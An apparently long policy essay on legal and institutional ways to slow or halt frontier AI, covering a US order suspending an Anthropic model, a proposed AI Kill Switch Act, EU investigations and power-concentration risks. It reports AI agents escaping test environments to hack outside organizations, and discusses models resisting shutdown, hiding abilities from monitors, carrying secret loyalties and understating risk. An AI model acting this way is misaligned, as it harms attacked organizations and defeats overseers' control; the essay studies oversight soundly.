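The restriction may have slowed Anthropic's research. It barred the company's own foreign employees from using Mythos for two weeks, at a time when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, though they could still use older models. Anthropic also sent senior technical staff to Washington and assigned people to work on the new classifier. Any lasting effect must have been small compared with the speed-up that METR reported in October, though METR's estimate was too imprecise to show a two-week slowdown in June.

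The order might have helped Anthropic's research slightly by freeing chips that had been serving Fable's users, unless those users switched to older models. Lifland and colleagues propose a pause that would instead keep the chips in use for customers. An order that withdraws a product from the public reduces the risk of misuse, but the developer can still build the next model.

The indirect effects could be larger. A company that expects officials to block its next release may put less money into building it, as the senators warned. It could also keep the model for its own researchers, leaving outsiders knowing less about the most capable AI while development continued.

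### Powers the President already has

The President has other emergency powers, though Congress designed none of them for stopping AI research.

In the scenario AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge six companies into one. In reality, the Act lets the President make companies accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. The President can also allocate materials and facilities for national defense, and has delegated much of this authority to the Commerce Secretary. Officials could in principle fill a company's datacenters with government jobs and crowd out its training runs, but the Act doesn't plainly authorize them to order a company to stop training because the training is dangerous.

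The Defense Production Act has been more useful for finding out what AI companies are doing than for stopping them. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's power to gather information to require developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department runs most of the resulting sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, the Act is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, because it protects "informational materials" and Trump's existing emergency declaration on information technology was meant for imports. It would be weaker still as a basis for halting training, since an American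 company training a model on its own chips may not be dealing with any foreigner.

By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, sets up a voluntary review in which developers show the government certain frontier models before release. It also directed agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, with an August deadline. At the start of that month, the senators wrote that many questions remained about how it would work. An executive order can't create a licensing requirement that Congress hasn't authorized, and any President can revoke it.

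Companies had reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Nolan reported that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had abilities similar to those that had prompted the Anthropic order. OpenAI said such reviews weren't sustainable. The June order probably made the voluntary system more effective, because every developer had seen what might happen if it refused.

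### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would explicitly give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress arrives in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to reintroduce it, because he will chair the House Democratic caucus and Democrats will control the House.

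Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, and shut it down. The rules would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside structured testing:

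- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behavior kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that an incident has occurred, he or she can order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights, and the department must check that the company obeyed and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request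 is denied. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The bill would not have authorized the June suspension, because a jailbreak by human testers isn't a covered incident. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. The government could argue that the breach was not red-teaming, the main kind of testing the bill excludes, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and the agents had broken out of theirs. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies.

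The bill is very broad in other ways. Models often pursue unintended goals, as in reward hacking, so the loss-of-control clause, read literally, could give the Secretary grounds to act against almost any large developer. The main restraint would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

The power to order a slowdown comes from a list of milder measures, such as slowing a model's inference or changing how much compute it gets. None of them is an order to stop training. The Secretary might claim authority to stop training under the general power to require proportionate action, but a developer could reply that the bill covers only systems the developer already sells. As written, the bill would let the Secretary recall a dangerous product, but it wouldn't reliably stop a company from automating its research with models it doesn't release.

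A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Over 18 days, the length of the June controls, the total would reach at most $360 million, less than 0.04 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a company more.

### The European Commission's investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it altogether. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

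The first cases concern the summer's breaches, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

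On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests to the companies and was assessing their replies.

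The companies may have a good defense, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either breach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Parts of the Act support each side. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an agent that escapes by accident. The Commission's case looks stronger against OpenAI because one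 of its two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Nolan describes as newly released. The case would be stronger still if that model was already on sale in Europe when the breach happened.

A narrow exemption would give the Commission some say over how American companies run their internal research. If the companies win, European regulators will mostly have to wait until a model reaches the market, and the riskiest period may be over by then. Even if the Commission won, it couldn't stop a training run in California, but could only make it more expensive to continue.

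### Speed, appeals and evidence

| | Commerce Department order, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | European Commission |
| Speed | About a day from the first call to the order | Immediate order after an incident | No formal case more than four months after the breach became public |
| Evidence | A report from Amazon and undisclosed intelligence, if any | The Secretary's own finding, with a later report to Congress | Company documents, Commission evaluations, outside experts |
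| Appeal | Mainly negotiation, with limited court review | Reconsideration within a week, then a federal appeals court | A chance to respond first, then the EU courts |
| Can it stop training? | No | Doubtful | Not directly |

The American order would have been far better in a real emergency. If a model had been helping criminals break into banks, Lutnick could have cut them off the same evening. The Commission was still reading documents 138 days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. This was partly because it had no enforcement powers until 2 August, but its procedure also gives companies time to answer at each stage.

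The speed of the order made mistakes harder to catch. The Commerce Department relied on findings from a company that invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, and develops its own AI models. The public accounts don't mention an independent check of those findings before the order. Government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, so the department could have quickly sought an expert opinion. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

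Anthropic would also have had trouble in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's authority. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". That gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but a lawsuit could have taken months, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

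In Europe, a developer can see the Commission's preliminary findings and reply before it is fined. It can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it. The Commission can use independent experts, including a scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models. So far, though, the Commission has mostly asked companies for their own accounts of what happened, and its system hasn't had to deal with an urgent danger.

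The Kill Switch Act would let the US government act quickly and would provide a written right of appeal, but it wouldn't require evidence from anyone independent of the government. It also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn what an order was based on. The Act doesn't say when an order expires or what a company must do to get its model back. Congress could fix much of this by making emergency orders lapse after, say, two weeks unless independent evaluators had seen the evidence and published a conclusion. Emergency limits under the MIRI treaty lapse in a similar way.

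### Asking a court for a halt

Opponents of frontier AI have also sought a halt through the courts instead of waiting for regulators. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Unlike the June order, the court order they want would apply directly to training.

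The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites repeated warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. California courts can order a business to stop an unfair practice. But private plaintiffs usually have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Judges can also decline such cases if they would have to settle complex economic policy that belongs to a legislature or an agency, as they probably would in a case about halting frontier AI.

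A trial would have advantages for examining the evidence. The plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and both sides could call experts and cross-examine the other's. No official in Washington could end the case by making a private deal with a favored company. A trial and its appeals could take years, but the plaintiffs could ask for a temporary order much sooner.

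If the nonprofits won, a judge would have to define "frontier" development, appoint someone to check that five companies had stopped, and decide when they could start again. The order wouldn't bind developers who weren't in the case, including those in China. The companies could appeal, and Congress or the state legislature could change the law, so the judge would have less freedom than Lutnick had in June. But a single court would still make decisions that the MIRI treaty leaves to two governments and a technical staff.

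## Arguments over whether a slowdown concentrates power

Depending on the plan, a court, a cabinet secretary, a treaty council or a company's own executives could gain the power to stop frontier AI. Some people fear that power more than the AI itself. Others think that without a slowdown, whoever wins the race will be far more powerful than any regulator.

### Why slowing down could concentrate control

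A slowdown needs rules about who may train a frontier model, and these rules tend to favor companies that can afford auditors, lawyers and licensed datacenters. The risk cap that Lifland and colleagues propose would also give existing companies a safety argument for keeping newcomers out.

Officials gain power too. In June, Lutnick decided which organizations could use Mythos, even though Congress had passed no law about slowing AI. Secrecy makes such decisions hard to challenge. Overseers learn which methods are dangerous and which projects look suspicious, and they often have good reasons to keep that information secret. If they announce that development must stay frozen or can safely resume, everyone else has to take their word for it.

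Some supporters of restraint share this worry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain as a source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain it. But the paper's central concern is that many international versions of restraint would concentrate power and centralize development, especially if they allow safety research and the eventual approval of more capable AI.

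A gentler slowdown can give its managers more decisions to make than a total ban would. To enforce a total ban, inspectors mainly have to find chips that are still training models. If safety researchers are to keep working on powerful models, somebody must also guard the models, choose the researchers, and decide when their results are good enough to go further.

A slowdown could also make a lead last longer. In a fast race, the leader may be far ahead but only for a few months. If governments let a few developers continue and hold everyone else back, those few could stay ahead for years. If the slowdown agreement then collapsed, whoever broke it first could pull ahead very quickly by using stockpiled compute, which Davidson compares to dry tinder.

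### Why racing could concentrate it more

Developers use their models internally for months before the public gets them. This delay matters more when progress is faster. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a three-month delay would give the company a model about 13 years of progress ahead of the public's, and it would need no license or emergency power to get that lead.

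Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that racing could also leave fewer developers. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Because training is expensive and an extra customer costs little to serve, frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly. The first company to automate its research could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals, or sabotaging them.

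A race also gives governments a reason to take over AI development. In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at all intellectual work. So a race could just as easily produce the single national project that critics expect from a slowdown.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. They say economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people to run them. Once AI is cheaper and better than human workers, organizations that keep their human staff lose to those that don't. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies that earn those profits can spend them on influencing politics and culture,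 which makes the change harder to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good argument for slowing the replacement of people by AI, but perhaps not for slowing the training of frontier models. Employers could go on replacing people with the models they already have. To address the problem the researchers describe, governments would also have to protect people's influence as AI spreads through the economy.

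Racing poses the greater danger of concentrated power, because the owner of an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone else's cooperation. The concentration that critics of a slowdown warn about has already partly happened. A slowdown that kept several developers in business and limited them all equally would avoid much of both dangers.

### Three routes to a coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But even a few battalions means hundreds of soldiers who have to cooperate. Forethought worries that AI could remove the need for their cooperation, and describes three ways this might happen, all of which assume AIs that surpass top human experts in areas like hacking, strategy and weapons design.

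The most visible way to concentrate power is for leaders to replace soldiers and officials with AIs that openly obey them. If an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse.

An international slowdown would weaken this route by reducing the pressure to rush robots into service. It would also give legislators time to adopt rules, such as Forethought's proposal that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. But a limit on training wouldn't stop a president from replacing civil servants with existing models. People also scrutinize leaders less in an emergency, which is when a government is most likely to order a halt.

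AI with a secret loyalty would let someone outside the chain of command do the same thing. A chief executive whose research staff were all AIs could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of these systems.

A slowdown probably helps most against an executive who tries to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. While people still do much of the research, the executive has to recruit accomplices or hide the work from colleagues. Auditors also have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if their own AIs are about as good as the ones they examine. But this advantage disappears if the slowdown leaves only one developer. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects so that one corrupted supplier can't control everything. A merger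 like the one in AI 2027 would make that impossible.

The remaining route to concentrated power is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few people might have millions of superhuman AI strategists and hackers while everyone else had much weaker AI. Those few people could use their AI to win elections, break into military systems, or build weapons in secret.

Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends on which use of AI it restricts. A nine-month wait before companies could use a new model for research would shrink the insiders' advantage. The June order increased that advantage by taking Fable away from the public while Anthropic's American employees could keep using the company's best models. Governments find it easier to restrict releases than internal research, so a hasty slowdown is likely to restrict releases and add to the insiders' advantage.

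Forethought proposes giving dangerous AI abilities to several trusted parties instead of one. Hacking tools would go first to people securing critical systems, and auditors would get the AIs that do AI research. Strategic advice would usually go to everyone. If it had to be restricted, every political party would still have it, as would company employees and some foreign governments. More people could then leak or misuse these abilities, but no leader would be the only one with a superhuman adviser.

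### A national project that oversees itself

Forethought uses a fictional story to show how the three routes could combine. In it, Nathan Reeves heads a government project that has absorbed all frontier AI development. He replaces the researchers with obedient AIs and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. No outside organization is advanced enough to find it. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

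Forethought acknowledges that a single project has some advantages. The project wouldn't have to race domestic competitors, it could spend more on safety, and it could protect its models better. But it would have less reason to share its best AI, and a flaw in its models could affect the whole government. Forethought would avoid centralizing unless other risks made it necessary.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the US government could run such a project more safely, without saying whether it should. The government would be both the developer and the overseer. It might not have to nationalize any companies if the President could use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the compute, though whether this would work in practice is disputed.

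Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress. Each major step would need approval from a supermajority of the board, including the start of training, the first internal use of a model, and any expansion of the model's access. The project's staff would have to present a safety case for each step. The proposal is based partly on the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

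Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by alerting a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. The person who asked for the stop would have to justify it within about an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause, with the board having the final say. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

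This is a good way to prevent accidents. A false alarm delays work by an hour, and a saboteur can't keep the project shut for long. It works much less well if the senior people are the problem, because they could resume training after an hour and people outside the project might never hear about it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an internal audit team to check whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could lead the team. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The Defense Department's inspector general also reports findings to Congress twice a year and then to the public, with sensitive material removed. METR has no comparable legal rights at Anthropic.

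But an inspector general's independence has limits. The law lets the Secretary of Defense block an audit that involves sensitive intelligence or operational plans, provided that Congress is notified. A secretary could probably use this power to block audits of most of a military AGI project. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the firings were unlawful but didn't reinstate those who had sued. The board's members might be vulnerable to removal too, since in June 2025 Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on which the board is also modeled.

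The project would also have a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks. At each checkpoint, the team would estimate the probability of outcomes such as losing control of the model. A 1983 National Research Council report on federal agencies recommended that officials distinguish between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staffs, because they might not communicate well. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AGI is dangerous enough to justify separate staffs, with regular meetings between them.

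Separating the risk team from the technical staff is worthwhile, because people who want to train the next model shouldn't calculate whether it is safe. However, the risk team would still depend on the technical staff for evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the team could make forecasts with the project's own models if the board agreed. A model with a secret loyalty might deliberately understate the risk.

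Both teams are better suited to catching honest mistakes than attempts to take power. A geopolitics division would prepare for an internal power grab, but Hastings-Woodhouse otherwise treats concentration of power as outside the paper's scope. No overseer is assigned to check whether the President is gaining too much control, and the President could appoint or dismiss many of them. Forethought would add oversight by courts, legislative committees and, ideally, allied countries. Allied inspectors would be particularly useful because an American president couldn't fire them.

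### Whether the people in charge would share power

In the discussion of whether *AI 2040* is really a deal, one commenter objects that the people who carry out a plan to share power might prefer a version in which they keep it. The commenter compares hoping that they would share power to hoping that several misaligned superintelligences would each look for human allies, when the superintelligences could make a deal with each other and leave people out. Voters could insist on a fairer version only if they judged every politician and policy by it, and the commenter is very pessimistic that they would. The commenter thinks only a complete shutdown avoids the problem.

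It isn't clear that a shutdown would prevent the concentration of power. A government that banned AI research for everyone else could keep a secret laboratory, which would be especially valuable without competitors. The leader of an AI race would also prefer to keep the benefits for itself. Because this objection applies to every plan, including having no plan, it isn't a reason to choose one over another. But it is a good reason to ask what would stop the people in charge of each plan from changing it to serve themselves.

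Forethought gives several reasons to think they might not switch. Removing some safeguards requires more than one party's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own. Removing others would hurt powerful people who could fight back. Many leaders who would never plan a coup might still seize power if an easy chance arose, so even safeguards that a determined leader could dismantle would prevent some attempts.

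Leaders also don't know which of them would win. If five equally strong leaders compete for total control, each has a 20 percent chance of getting it and an 80 percent chance of living under one of the others. Most would be better off with rules that stop all five. This argument is strong while the outcome is uncertain, but it weakens as one leader pulls ahead. Under Plan A, the United States and China would know from the start that only their votes counted, so other countries would have to secure any protections before signing.

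Rivalry among the people in charge can sometimes unintentionally protect everyone else. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* imagines European governments using a shared European AI to process state secrets. None of them would want the others to read its secrets, so they would set up a system to check for spying, and private customers could use the same AI. The post's author wasn't comforted by a choice between European, Chinese and American regulators. Rivalry also protects the public only when the public wants the same protection as the governments, which might all want to keep their secrets from each other without wanting limits on watching their own citizens.

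### Reforming institutions instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both sides pay too much attention to how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They now expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They think many AI executives assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they assume the same.

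Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. For instance, AI may soon discover drugs much faster than clinical trials can test them, and they would ask how to speed up the trials without making them less safe. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defenses that still work when a dangerous model gets out. They call this resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk.

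Resilience would reduce the need for powerful overseers. If banks and hospitals can withstand an AI-assisted attack, less depends on an official making the right decision about a particular model. And if organizations change slowly, exclusive access to a highly capable AI may be less useful to a plotter than Forethought fears, because the plotter would still need soldiers, judges and civil servants to cooperate.

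Workers can check abuses of power by refusing to carry them out, but only while people do those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out, and careless reform could speed this up. A government that replaced its election staff with AI to modernize might run elections more efficiently, but it would lose the people who could refuse to falsify a count.

The evidence doesn't yet show how much time there is for reform. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The faster progress that METR reported at Anthropic in October was on well-specified tasks. Both results fit the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. If AI soon becomes good at work that is hard to check, most reforms will come too late. Stronger defenses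 and better courts would still be worth having, but they take years to build, which is an argument for slowing down.

### Illustration: five overseers

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who appoints the overseers and what each may do alone. Suppose five bodies oversee a developer, and each has a 30 percent chance of capture, meaning that somebody with an interest in the outcome gains control of it. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are captured is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If one person appoints and controls all five, anyone who captures that person gains control of them all, and the chance is 30 percent.

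Real overseers would fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared weakness accounts for most of the risk of losing them all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody captures the appointer and, through it, all five overseers. Otherwise each faces a separate risk of about 22 percent, which keeps its overall risk at 30 percent. The chance of losing all five is then about 10 percent, roughly 40 times the chance for independent overseers. Adding a sixth or a twentieth overseer with the same appointer would barely reduce it.

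Suppose each overseer also has a 10 percent chance of honestly mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one. If any one of the five can stop the work, the chance of a mistaken stop is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Requiring more of them to agree reduces that chance but makes it easier to block a stop that is needed. The table assumes that the overseers are independent and that those free of capture always recognize a real danger. Its last column counts only honest mistakes.

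| Overseers who must agree to stop | Chance that capture blocks a needed stop | Chance of a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 41% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.001% |

Someone who captures overseers might also want a stop, for example to hurt a competitor. If any one of the five overseers can trigger a stop, the chance that this person controls enough of them is 83 percent. If three must agree, the chance falls to 16 percent.

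Every rule in the table has a weakness, but publishing a warning and ordering a stop don't need the same rule. Each overseer should be able to publish alone, which leaves only a 0.24 percent chance that all five are silenced by capture. A mistaken warning would do some harm, but the other four could publish their disagreement the next day. A long stop should need the agreement of two or three overseers, because a mistaken one can set a company back by months or let a less careful rival take the lead. One overseer could still order a stop of a few hours or days, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, because a mistaken stop that short would do little harm.

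The people who can order a stop shouldn't also control what the other overseers publish. Otherwise, they could halt a company's work and hide the evidence that it was safe, or let dangerous work continue and hide the warnings. A company or government that can redact all five overseers' reports has much the same power as a single appointer. Overseers may have to withhold a dangerous algorithm, but each could still publish whether it thought the work should stop and whether anyone had prevented it from giving its reasons.
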